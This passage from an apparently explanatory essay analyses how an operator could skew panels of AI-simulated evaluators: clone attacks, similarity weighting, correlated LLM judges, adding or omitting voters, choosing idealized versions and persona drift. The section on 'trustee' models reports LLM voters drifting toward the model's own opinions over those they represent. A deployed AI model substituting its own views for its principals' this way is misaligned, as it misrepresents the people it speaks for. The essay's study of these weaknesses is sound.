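| 0 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.80 to 1.03 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.50 | **0.91 to 0.89** |

*Bold marks a changed verdict.*

It now takes six copies to make A beat B, compared with two when every evaluator has a full vote. The copies add little to A's total. They help A mainly by reducing the weight of the B supporters, whose sums grow by 1/3 with every copy.

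A designer could prevent this by counting two evaluators as similar only if they are very close, setting s to 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. But then the operator can add ten altered versions of Ann, each close enough to Ann to count as similar to her but not close enough to count as similar to one another. Each version has a sum of 2 and gets half a vote, while Ann has a sum of 11 and gets one eleventh of a vote. Together they have about 5.1 votes, nearly all of them held by the altered versions.

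### Weights that resist near-copies

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, look for weights without such faults. Their main application is the benchmark, a collection of tasks for testing AI models, in which several tasks may measure almost the same ability. Each task acts as a voter on which model is best. They represent the voters as points with a distance between every two, and ask that the weights meet five conditions:

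1. Every point has some weight.
2. Points that occupy symmetrical positions have equal weights.
3. Points that are very close together have nearly equal weights, so near-copies can't take the original's weight for themselves.
4. Moving the points slightly changes the weights only slightly.
5. Adding a near-copy of a point hardly affects the weights of points beyond a fixed distance from it.

The threshold rule breaks the third condition because two almost identical evaluators can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The graded rule breaks the fifth condition if B supporters count as distant from A supporters, with whom they agree on one comparison in three.

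Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that these conditions conflict with a natural stronger one, that a group of near-copies always has nearly the same total weight as the one evaluator it replaces. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are close together and Dan is far from them. Dan should get half the weight and the other three should share the rest. If Ben and Cara are much closer to each other than to Ann, they count as near-copies within the group, so Ann gets 1/4 and they get 1/8 each. If the three are equally far apart, symmetry gives them 1/6 each. As all three move closer together, the panels in these two cases become almost indistinguishable, but Ann still gets 1/4 in one and 1/6 in the other.

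In their solution, each evaluator is the center of a ball of radius *r*. For each location, the evaluators whose balls contain it split one vote equally. An evaluator's weight is its share of all votes. On a line, with *r* = 1 and evaluators at 0, 1 and 10, the first two have overlapping intervals and get 30% each, while the third gets 40%. If the first two were at the same point, they would get 25% each and the third 50%.

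Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that this method meets all five conditions in ordinary Euclidean space, where adding a near-copy hardly affects evaluators at least 2*r* away. Exact weights may take too long to compute for large panels, but random sampling gives good estimates. The method fails the symmetry condition if distance is the sum of the differences along each axis. They leave open whether another method would succeed with that distance. They also take the distance measure as given, so whoever uses the method has to decide what makes two evaluators alike.

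### How many independent evaluators a panel contains

The expression for the votes of a group of near-copies also appears in statistics, as a formula by Leslie Kish for the effective size of a sample. Suppose *k* evaluators estimate the same quantity, their errors have standard deviation σ, and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is *r*. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of *n* independent evaluators has a variance of σ²/n, so the panel is as informative as

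n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent evaluators. Uncorrelated errors give *n* = *k*, and perfectly correlated ones give *n* = 1. The formula puts a number on the earlier argument that a predictable second verdict adds no evidence.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied it to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, each model classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and counted a model as wrong if its label differed from the most common human label.

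On the main dataset, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. On the other two datasets, they were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48. With a correlation of 0.39, adding more similar models could never raise this number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one.

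Kohli also simulated a majority vote by models with the same individual error rates but independent errors. That vote was right about 94% of the time on the main dataset. The actual panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%, and on the other two datasets the best member beat the panel.

More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped. One established method estimates each model's error rates from the pattern of votes, and another weights the models by their measured accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual performance and the performance expected if its members erred independently, even though the second method used the correct answers. A third method, the closest to similarity weighting, chose weights to reduce correlated errors. It closed 20.6% of the gap on a further dataset, where models chose the better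 of two chatbot answers, but did worse than a simple majority vote on one of the original three datasets. Weighting can keep redundant evaluators from dominating a panel, but it can't add information that all the members lack.

Drawing the models from different companies also didn't help much. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat larger benefit from variety. In that study, seven models checked product descriptions with three prompts each, making 21 judges. Three judges from different families were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. The full panel also did better than any single judge, although its votes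 helped decide which labels the experts reviewed. But by Kish's formula, the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

### Which verdicts a single ballot can change

A panel's effective number is an average over many decisions, so it doesn't show how easily an operator could flip a particular one. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven language models judge whether 3,241 computer programs were correct without running them. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen model's vote with the result of running part of the program's test suite. The effective number barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.57, but accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%.

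The whole improvement came from votes that had split 4 to 3, about a sixth of the total, where accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. Accuracy didn't change on the other votes, because replacing one ballot can narrow a 5 to 2 majority to 4 to 3 but can't reverse it. With an even number of judges, the effect also depends on how ties are counted. If a tie among six judges counts as "incorrect", replacing one ballot can overturn a 4 to 2 vote for "correct" by producing a tie, but not a 4 to 2 vote for "incorrect".

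An operator can shift the margin more by replacing an opponent than by copying a supporter. On the panel of nine, B beats A by 5 to 4, so replacing one B supporter with an A supporter reverses the majority, while copying takes two extra runs. Shu's result covers only panels where every ballot counts equally. If ballots have unequal weights, replacing one of weight *w* can shift the margin by 2*w*. Similarity weighting gives the most weight to evaluators who resemble nobody else, so replacing one of them can overturn the widest margins.

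### When there is no right answer

All three studies used tasks with reference answers, so the researchers could tell when a model was wrong. A panel that chooses between futures has no such answers. If the operator used the majority's verdict as the reference, a minority with shared convictions would appear to keep making the same errors, and correlation-based weights would reduce its influence. Kohli acknowledges a milder form of this problem, in which the most common label on items that divide people may reflect a preference rather than a correct answer.

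Leaving out the reference answers and correlating the verdicts directly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose evaluators score a hundred worlds, half of which are obviously catastrophic. Their scores will be highly correlated even if each evaluator judged the worlds alone, because the worlds differ so much.

The results suggest that simulated people may agree because of the language models they run on, even when those models differ. To find out, an operator would have to compare the simulated people with real ones. In Kohli's comparison of models with people, samples of ten human labels per item were worth 5.8 independent people on the main dataset, far more than the nine models were worth. If simulations of a group of people agree much more often than the people do, the excess probably comes from the simulator. The study doesn't show how large this excess would be for value judgments, or for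 newer models than those Kohli tested.

### Similar verdicts or a shared origin

To use similarity weights, the operator has to decide what "similar" means. Verdicts are the easiest data to collect, but the operator can't use them to tell copies from people who agree. If evaluators count as similar only when they submit the same ranking, the four A supporters share one vote, the three B supporters share another, and the two C supporters share a third. This is the earlier rule of one ballot per distinct ranking, which turns a 99 to 1 vote between two worlds into a tie.

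Giving less weight to evaluators with similar verdicts also penalizes successful persuasion. Suppose nine evaluators with different opinions discuss two worlds, A and B, and eight come to agree on A for good reasons. Their eight votes then count as one, so the remaining evaluator can block them.

The alternative is to measure similarity by origin, so that evaluators count as similar only when they represent the same person. The four A supporters then keep four votes, because a person's weight doesn't depend on whether other people agree with her. If the operator makes two copies of one of them, her three runs get a third of a vote each, and B still beats A by 5 to 4.

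Origin can also mean the model an evaluator runs on or the data used to create it, and these two definitions can produce very different weights. If the simulations of all nine people run on the same language model, judging similarity by model merges the panel into one evaluator. That may be sensible for a factual question, because the nine answers may contain the same mistakes. It makes little sense when the panel represents nine people with a right to a say, because they would lose their separate votes due to the operator's choice of software. Improving the simulations is a better remedy for shared errors in such a panel.

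Measuring origin requires trustworthy records of which person each run represents and which original each altered version came from. The operator is best placed to keep these records but also has the most to gain from falsifying them. If it registers Ann's two copies as new people called Anna and Anne, the weighting formula treats them as new people. Berriaud and Wattenhofer make a similar point about fake accounts in computer networks. Their weights could limit the influence of fake accounts once someone has detected them, so the hard part becomes detection.

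### Disguised copies and convenient measures

An operator can try to evade similarity weights by making its copies look different. If the measure compares verdicts on many past ballots, the operator can create versions of Ann that disagree about trivial matters but all support A on the ballot the operator wants to win. By the earlier formula, ten versions with a similarity of 0.9 have 1.1 votes in total. Lowering their similarity to 0.5 gives them 1.8 votes, and lowering it to 0.1 gives them 5.3. The votes of genuine evaluators who resemble one another still count for less.

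Disguised copies can also gain extra weight under the ball method when evaluators have many measurable features. Designers often compare texts by using a model to convert each one into a list of about a thousand numbers, which are its coordinates in a thousand-dimensional space. In so many dimensions, two balls overlap by less than 1% even if their centres are only a fifth of a radius apart. Ten versions of Ann at that distance from one another would get almost ten full votes. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that copies share weight when they are close enough, and they must be closer together as the number of dimensions grows.

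The other attack changes the similarity measure but not the evaluators. Suppose the five evaluators who put A last come from the same city, while the four A supporters come from four other cities. B beats A 5 to 4 if each person counts separately, but A wins 4 to 1 if each city counts once. An operator who sees the verdicts first can look for a measure that groups its opponents together and keeps its allies separate, and could probably find an innocent-sounding reason for using it. This is the kind of gerrymandering that worried Yudkowsky.

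Even after everyone has agreed on a measure, its settings affect the weights. If two runs of Ann are at 0 on a line and Ben is at 10, the ball method with a radius of 1 gives Ann's runs half the total weight, as it should. With a radius of 100, all three intervals overlap almost completely, and Ann's runs get 65%. Copying an evaluator therefore increases its weight again if the operator can make the radius much larger than the typical distance between evaluators.

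Fixing the measure and its settings before anyone sees the verdicts would prevent the second attack. But it would make the first attack easier if the operator knows the measure while creating evaluators. Similarity of origin is less exposed to this problem, because changing Ann's opinions doesn't change whom she represents, as long as nobody has falsified the records.

### Agreement across groups

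A related remedy is to favor worlds that appeal to people who usually disagree, without changing the evaluators' weights. The simplest version divides people into groups and ranks each proposal by its lowest approval rate in any group, a method that *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes as max-min agreement.

Suppose the panel of nine is split into two groups, the four A supporters and the other five, and each evaluator approves of its first two choices. Everyone approves of B, but nobody in the second group approves of A and nobody in the first approves of C. B therefore scores 100% and the others 0%, however many times the operator runs any of the nine, as long as copies stay in the same group as their originals.

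Copying can still change the result within a divided group. If 60 of a group's 100 members approve of a world, adding 100 copies of opponents lowers the group's approval from 60% to 30%. The operator can also influence the result by deciding how to draw the groups, much as they could by choosing a similarity measure.

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, infers viewpoints from people's past ratings instead. Volunteers write short notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, predict the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

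μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generously this user rates. The last term is large when the user's viewpoint fᵤ matches the note's slant fₙ. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness beyond what viewpoints and generosity explain. The system publishes a note only if iₙ is high enough.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain this as fitting a straight line to a graph of ratings against viewpoints. The line's slope is the note's slant, and its height at the middle of the viewpoint scale determines the note's score. Suppose four raters with viewpoint −1 rate a note 1, and five with viewpoint +1 rate it 0. The best-fitting line has a height of 0.5 in the middle. Adding a hundred copies of the first four raters doesn't change the line, because it already passes through both groups. If both groups rated the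 note 1, the height would be 1. A large one-sided coalition therefore gains little from its size, because the algorithm attributes its support to viewpoint.

This example holds the raters' viewpoints fixed. In practice, the algorithm estimates them from the same ratings and penalizes extreme values, so enough copies could still affect the result. It also needs many ratings. The early version that Wojcik and colleagues studied had about 160,000 from some 7,500 raters. A panel that judged three worlds once would reveal very little about its members' viewpoints, so the operator would first have to collect their verdicts on many other worlds.

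There is evidence that the method works as intended. Wojcik and colleagues compared it with an earlier rule that required 84% of a note's ratings to be favourable. In surveys, people with different political views found the notes selected by the newer method more helpful, and users who saw such notes on the platform shared the annotated posts less. However, *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X's version places everyone on a single line to avoid reading too much into limited data. Evaluators judging whole futures may disagree about population, equality and the treatment of animals at once, and agreement across one of these divides wouldn't imply agreement across the others.

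Requiring broad agreement also means that many good proposals fail. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in several languages, cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never gained enough agreement to appear. When a note fails, the post stays as it was. Similarly, a panel that rejects every proposed world leaves the status quo in place, so evaluators who prefer the status quo can keep it by rejecting every alternative.

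Selvam and colleagues showed in simulations using X's data that coordinated raters can fake agreement across groups by first building contrasting rating histories and then all supporting the same note. X responded by computing a second score from ratings it had asked contributors to give, and it withholds a note if the two scores differ too much.

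## Adding and leaving out evaluators who are not copies

An operator can change a panel's verdict without copying anyone, by leaving out a few opponents or adding people whose views suit the operator. Similarity weights based on origin don't prevent this, because every evaluator may represent a different real person.

### Control by adding and deleting voters

Voting theorists call this kind of interference electoral control. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, imagine a chairman who wants one candidate to win. He can't change how anyone votes, but he can change who votes. In the vocabulary of panels, two of the problems they define are:

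- **Control by adding voters:** the operator has a fixed pool of outsiders and asks whether admitting *K* of them would make its preferred world the only winner.
- **Control by deleting voters:** the operator asks whether leaving out *K* or fewer members of the panel would do so.

Bartholdi and colleagues assume that the chairman knows everyone's preferences. They accept that this may be unrealistic, but they assume it to show that some elections are hard to control even with perfect information. The assumption is quite realistic for simulated evaluators, because the operator can run every possible member and read the verdicts before deciding who sits on the panel.

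In the panel of nine, four evaluators rank the worlds A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, B, A. If the operator leaves out any two of the five who put A last, A beats both B and C by 4 to 3 and becomes the pairwise winner. Making A the Borda winner takes one more omission. Leaving out an evaluator who ranks B first takes two points from B and one from C, while A keeps its 8. After two such omissions A and B tie at 8, and after three A wins by 8 to 6.

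| Rule | Copies for A to win | Omissions for A to win | Copies for C to win | Omissions for C to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Instant runoff | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Borda count | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

*Copies are of one evaluator who ranks the named world first. Ties do not count as wins.*

Leaving out evaluators works well for A because its opponents only slightly outnumber its supporters. C has just two supporters, so under plurality the operator has to leave out evaluators from both of the other groups for C to win.

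Scores behave in much the same way. With the earlier scores of 100, 70, 60, 40, 40, 30, 30, 20 and 20 and a pass mark of 50, leaving out the two lowest raises the mean from 45.6 to 52.9, and the world passes. Raising the median to the pass mark takes three omissions, the same as the number of copies it took.

Under some rules that ignore copies, it is harder to change the verdict by leaving evaluators out. Under maximin, or the Borda count with one ballot per distinct ranking, the operator has to leave out all five of A's opponents before A wins. But if a rule requires unanimity and only one evaluator objects, leaving out that evaluator changes the verdict, however large the panel is.

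The operator can also change the result without leaving anyone out. Bartholdi and colleagues consider a chairman who divides the voters into two committees. Each committee nominates a candidate, and then all the voters choose between the two nominees. Suppose both of C's supporters sit on a committee with one A supporter and one B supporter, and the other five evaluators form the second committee. If the committees use plurality, the first nominates C and the second nominates A. C then beats A by 5 to 4 in the final vote, although C had the fewest first places on the undivided panel.

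### Rules under which control is hard to compute

Most voting rules are open to this kind of control in principle, so Bartholdi and colleagues ask how much computation the chairman needs. They call a rule vulnerable if he can always use a fast method to find out whether he can succeed. A method is fast if its running time grows like some fixed power of the size of the election, such as its square. They call a rule resistant if the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one in every case. The known methods can take exponential time, which might, for example, double with each additional voter.

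Plurality is vulnerable to both adding and deleting voters. Each evaluator counts for one world only, so the operator can work out whom to add or leave out by counting supporters. To make C win on the panel of nine, the operator leaves out the three excess supporters of A and the two of B.

Pairwise voting, in which a world must beat every other head to head, is resistant to both. Each evaluator affects every contest, and can help a world against some rivals while hurting it against others. Suppose A is tied with each of ten rivals, and the operator may add three people from a pool of 100 outsiders, none of whom ranks A first. A wins only if at least two of the three rank it above each rival. If one of them ranks a rival above A, the other two must both rank A above that rival, so the operator can't tell how useful an outsider is without knowing who the other two will be. The operator can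 still try all 161,700 possible trios. With 1,000 outsiders and thirty places to fill, the number of combinations has 58 digits, which is too many to try.

The pattern reverses when someone changes the list of worlds instead of the voters. Plurality is resistant to adding candidates, because each new candidate takes votes from several others. Pairwise voting is immune, because a world that already loses to some rival still loses to it after others join the ballot. So under pairwise voting, the hardest rule for the operator to control, a planner can't rescue a losing world by proposing more worlds.

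Unequal weights can make control hard even with few worlds. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2013), in *Weighted Electoral Control*, prove that controlling an election by adding or deleting weighted voters is computationally easy under plurality with a fixed number of candidates. The same problem is NP-complete under the Borda count with as few as three candidates, and hard under rules that always elect a pairwise winner.

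Their proof for the Borda count shows why the problem is hard. Suppose a panel has one evaluator of weight 10, who ranks the worlds B, A, C. The outsiders all rank them C, A, B, and their weights add up to 20. If the operator adds outsiders with a total weight of *W*, B has 20 points, A has 10 + *W* and C has 2*W*. A matches or beats B only if *W* is at least 10, and matches or beats C only if *W* is at most 10. So A can share first place only if the operator finds outsiders whose weights add up to exactly 10. Weights of 7, 6, 4 and 3 allow this, while 9, 6, 3 and 2 don't. Deciding whether a long list of numbers contains such a group is an NP-complete problem.

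### Why hardness gives a panel little protection

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Bartholdi and colleagues point out that it shows only that some sufficiently large elections are difficult to control, not that typical ones are. An operator that fails to find a way to control a few unusual panels can still control the rest.

A panel may also be small enough to search completely. Nine evaluators can form 511 non-empty sub-panels. B is the pairwise winner in 225 of these, A in 130 and C in 10, while the other 146 produce a tie for the lead. A computer can list them all in a fraction of a second, so the operator can find a sub-panel that picks whichever of the three worlds they want.

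An anonymous rule depends only on how many evaluators submit each ranking, so the operator doesn't need to search every sub-panel. Counted this way, the panel of nine has 59 distinct sub-panels. A panel of 900 in the same proportions has about 24 million, which an ordinary computer can still search easily. The search becomes hard only when there are many worlds, and therefore many different rankings. The weighted version is hard only when the weights are large numbers, because if they are small whole numbers, the operator can work through the possible totals one by one.

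Even when the best solution is too hard to compute, a slightly worse one may be enough. For several hard cases of weighted control, Faliszewski and colleagues give fast methods that find a solution whose number of changes is at most a limited multiple of the minimum. The methods cover rules in which each voter approves a fixed number of candidates. An operator with spare time and computing power has little reason to insist on the minimum.

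The hardness results for adding voters depend on a fixed pool of outsiders. A chairman can register only people who exist, but an operator that writes its own evaluators can create as many as it likes who rank A first, or copy an A supporter, so again it only has to count. The problem is hard only for an operator that has to choose among real people.

An operator may only want to stop a particular world from winning. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, show that blocking a candidate by adding or deleting voters is easy under plurality, approval voting and pairwise voting. To stop B from being the pairwise winner, the operator only needs one rival to tie with B, so it can consider each rival separately and choose the easiest. On the panel of nine, leaving out one of the five evaluators who prefer B to A produces a 4 to 4 tie. If the panel keeps the status quo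 whenever there is no pairwise winner, an operator that prefers the status quo needs only that one omission.

### Choosing which version of a person sits

A fixed list of people with one vote each would rule out all the moves described so far. But if the panel consists of idealized people, the operator would still have a similar power, because there is more than one way to idealize someone.

Suppose Ben ranks the worlds B, C, A today. A version of Ben who has read a long report on the risks of B might rank them A, B, C. Another version, who has read an equally long report on the risks of A, might still rank them B, C, A. Both are better informed than Ben is now, and both could fairly claim to speak for him. If the operator replaces Ben with the first version, A gains a supporter and B loses one. A then beats both B and C by 5 to 4 and becomes the pairwise winner, even though the panel still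 has nine members representing the same nine people.

Changing an evaluator's version is more effective than copying or omitting an evaluator because it can raise A's count and lower its rival's at the same time. On a panel of 900 in the same proportions, A needs 101 copies or 101 omissions to become the pairwise winner, but only 51 changed versions. Under the Borda count, it needs 401 copies or 134 changed versions. The operator can also try many combinations, since nine people with three versions each make 19,683 different panels.

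The operator can also choose the order of arguments. If a simulated person hears ten arguments and the first ones affect how it hears the rest, there are more than 3.6 million possible orders. The operator could run many orders and average the results, as it should with repeated runs of one simulation. Averaging works less well for versions that differ in what they know. Each version's answer is an opinion formed on different evidence rather than a noisy measurement of one opinion, so someone has to decide how much each body of evidence should count.

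Time horizons are particularly easy to adjust. Suppose Ben's life is scored out of 100 in five-year periods. Under A it would score 70 in the first period and 40 in each of the next five, and under B it would score 50 in all six. The operator chooses the world with the higher total, counting each period for less than the one before it. A wins if each period counts 70% as much as the previous one, but B wins if it counts 75% as much. Few people could say which of those percentages reflects their real interests, so the operator can pick the one that gives the result it needs.

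This choice is unavoidable if the panel is to idealize people. Keeping Ben as he is would also favor some worlds over others, because it would preserve his mistakes. In Yudkowsky's example, leaving Fred as he is means giving him the empty box.

### Delegates and trustees

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this choice matters for language models that vote on people's behalf. In the terms it takes from political theory, a delegate votes as the people it represents would vote, while a trustee uses its own judgment about what is good for them. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that using such judgment was a representative's duty. Fulay and colleagues compare the trustee to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

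The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans from varied backgrounds. Four models then voted on a series of policies on behalf of each person. As a delegate, a model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well the person would fare after a yes vote and after a no vote, either in the short and long term or over six five-year periods. A formula combined these estimates into a vote, and the researchers varied the weight it gave to the long term. They also asked each model for its own opinion, without a biography.

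On policies that divide experts, such as a higher minimum wage or more immigration, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the model's own opinion. Agreement with it rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o, from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet, from 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku and from 62% to 73% for GPT-4o mini. The effect on different groups was very uneven:

| Simulated voters | Agreement with the model as delegates | As long-term trustees |
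|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

*Contested policies only, averaged over the four models.*

Changing the role from delegate to trustee sometimes reversed the majority. On increasing immigration, 46% of Claude Haiku's delegates agreed with the model, compared with 92% of its trustees. With GPT-4o mini, agreement on longer sentences for violent crime rose from 41% to 91%. But on letting race and gender count in hiring and admissions, agreement among Claude Haiku's voters fell from 57% to 26%.

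Trustees also became more uniform. For GPT-4o, agreement with the model on universal healthcare rose from 65% to 100%, so a hundred voters with different lives all ended up with the same opinion. Like the judges in Kohli's study, the members of such a panel are correlated, so the panel gives much less information than its size suggests.

On policies where experts largely agree, the trustees mostly moved towards the experts' view. For example, average support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Idealization is supposed to have this effect, but every model's own opinion already matched the experts' view on these policies, so the experiment can't show whether a voter became better informed or just took on the model's opinion.

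It also can't show whether the delegates or the trustees represented anyone well, because the voters were invented. Nobody could ask a real Republican whether she would endorse her trustee's vote. Fulay and colleagues suggest asking real people in future work, and think people should at least know when a system is using its judgment on their behalf. Choosing between whole futures would probably make the problem worse, because a future combines many contested policies and there is no expert consensus on which future is best.

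The researchers compared the two roles openly and weren't trying to get any policy passed. The way they built the voters accidentally skewed the results towards the models' opinions. An operator would be selecting deliberately if it looked at both sets of votes and used the one it liked. The study shows that such an operator would often have two quite different results to choose from.

### Leaving people out of a consensus

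Research with real people also provides evidence about omissions. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model with 70 billion parameters to write statements that a small group could accept. Several of the same researchers later worked on the related British experiment on digital representatives.

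Participants in groups of four or five wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The model drafted sixteen statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how much each participant would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. The participants then rated the chosen statement from 1 to 7.

For some statements, the researchers silently left one or two of the group's five opinions out of the model's input. The people left out agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less than those whose opinions the model used (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but didn't rate the statements as significantly less well written. The statements therefore depended on whose opinions went into them, and weren't just pleasant wording that would appeal to anyone.

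In the same project, choosing drafts by the least satisfied member's predicted agreement, instead of the group's average predicted agreement, made no clear difference to either the average or the lowest rating. Bakker and colleagues suggest that drafts chosen by the average already took minority views into account. The aggregation rule may therefore matter less than who is in the group, at least for statements meant to please everyone.

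The researchers left people out deliberately, but not to get a particular statement. The half-point effect on those people therefore doesn't show what a hostile operator could do by looking for the omissions that shift the statement furthest. The experiment also didn't test whether leaving someone out can flip a choice, because the model could always look for a compromise, which isn't possible for a panel that must pick one of three worlds.

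### How detailed biographies skewed simulated elections

Leike's procedure starts from background texts written by real participants. An operator that needs thousands of evaluators may prefer to have a language model write the texts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, found that this can greatly skew the verdict.

The researchers used census figures to sample 1,000 people per state with realistic combinations of age, sex, race and home state. Language models then added detail in stages, starting with measurable facts such as income and occupation, chosen from set categories. The next stage included political affiliation and hobbies, and the last kind of persona was a free description of a life. Six open models produced about a million personas. Language models then answered questions as these people, including how they would vote in the US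 presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024.

The least detailed personas came closest to the real results. As the models added detail, the simulated electorate moved to the left. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas for 2024, an election the Republicans won, every state voted Democratic in the most detailed version. The drift also appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models had probably seen those results during training. It persisted when one model wrote the personas and another played them, and several prompts that asked for neutrality made no substantial difference.

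The skew also appeared outside elections. The more a model wrote about its personas, the more they preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheap polluting one, the liberal arts to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The descriptions also became more positive in tone, which may be part of the reason.

Nobody intended this, and an ordinary check for balance would probably have missed it. The census-based starting points fixed the mix of ages, races and states before the models added anything, so a panel could match the population on all of those measures and still lean heavily to one side. Adding more members wouldn't help, because the biographies all lean the same way.

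An operator that knew about the drift could use it to steer the verdict. It could ask for rich life stories to get a progressive verdict, or argue for bare census facts, which leave less room for invention, to get a more conservative one. Either request would sound like a reasonable attempt to improve quality.

Li and colleagues could measure the error in simulated elections by comparing them with real results. They had no such benchmark for the questions about cars and films, so they could observe the drift but not tell which answer was right. Judgments about whole futures also lack a benchmark. The study gives a reason to expect that longer biographies would change a panel's verdict on them, but we can't use it to predict the direction or size of the change.

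### Hundreds of defensible settings

Even with real people as the originals, the operator has many small decisions to make. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, examined how much these decisions matter. He took 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One measured their gut feelings about Black and white Americans, and the other measured their belief that people generally get what they deserve. He then simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying four things:

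- which of nine models answered
- how random its answers were, or how much reasoning it did
- how much it knew about each person's background
- whether it saw the questions all together, one scale at a time or one by one

Among the real people, the two scales correlated at 0.26, but in the simulations the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Some setups therefore implied that people with a stronger belief in a just world were much more likely to favor one racial group, and others implied the opposite.

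Small changes to the setup could change the correlation a lot. The most accurate setup used GPT-3.5 with detailed backgrounds and a temperature of 1 (temperature controls randomness), and had a correlation of 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to 0.00. Randomness between runs probably doesn't explain most of the spread, because the setups with a temperature of zero covered the full range from −0.40 to 0.78.

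No setup was best at everything. Setups that ranked the 85 people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to be worse at reproducing the correlation between the scales. An operator whose simulated people do well on ordinary survey questions can't assume they will also judge futures well.

Part of the apparent inaccuracy comes from the small sample. When Cummins repeatedly split the real people in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulations typically missed by 0.26. On this test the simulations did nearly as well as more human data would have. But seven of the best setups had little or no information about anyone's background, so they could hardly have been representing particular people.

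In a second study, Cummins reran published research that had used simulated survey respondents, trying 66 alternative setups. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Someone who reported only one setup could have presented the simulation as either poor or very good.

Accidental variation of this kind makes it easy for an operator to deliberately select the result it wants. If each of twenty reasonable setups has an independent 10% chance of making A win, an operator that tries all twenty has an 88% chance of finding at least one that does. It can then present that setup as the only one it considered, without changing the list of people or their votes, and each of its decisions would look defensible on its own.

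Cummins measured correlations between survey answers, not panel choices, so his results don't show how often a change of setup would flip a choice between worlds. A world that nearly everyone prefers might win under all 252 setups, while one that leads by 5 to 4 might win under only a few.

Some people are also harder to simulate than others. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which presents a newer method for simulating survey respondents, cautions against replacing surveys with simulated samples, particularly for groups that are scarce in the models' training data. If a simulator gives members of such a group opinions closer to the majority's, the panel's verdict will leave out the group's actual views even though the panel nominally includes them.

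## Limiting how many evaluators an operator can plant

Counting evaluators gives the operator a reason to add more, but ignoring their number discards most of the information a panel could provide. A designer may therefore prefer to keep something close to majority voting and restrict the operator, by charging for extra votes, raising the winning threshold to allow for planted votes, or drawing the panel by lot from a fixed roll. Each method depends on an assumption that an operator may be able to break.

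### Charging for extra votes

Conitzer's lottery, which ignores any majority short of unanimity, assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer asked what a rule can do when a second vote costs something, even if only the effort of opening another email account. In their model there are two worlds, and getting the preferred one is worth 1 to an evaluator. The first vote is free and each further vote costs *c*, expressed as a fraction of what the voter stands to gain.

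Under their rule, a world with all the votes wins. If both worlds have votes and one leads by *m*, the leader wins with probability

min(1, 1/2 + *cm*).

With *c* = 0.15, a vote of 5 to 2 is a lead of three and gives the leader a chance of 0.5 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.95. A lead of four or more raises that chance to 1. Once an evaluator has voted for its favourite world, another vote raises that world's chance by at most *c*, which is no more than the vote costs, so the evaluator gains nothing by casting it.

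Among rules that treat the worlds alike, satisfy participation and remove the incentive to vote twice, this one gives the leader the highest possible chance of winning at every vote count. A tie has to be settled by a fair coin toss, and each extra vote in the lead can raise the leader's chance by at most *c*, so a lead of *m* votes can raise it by at most *cm* above one half.

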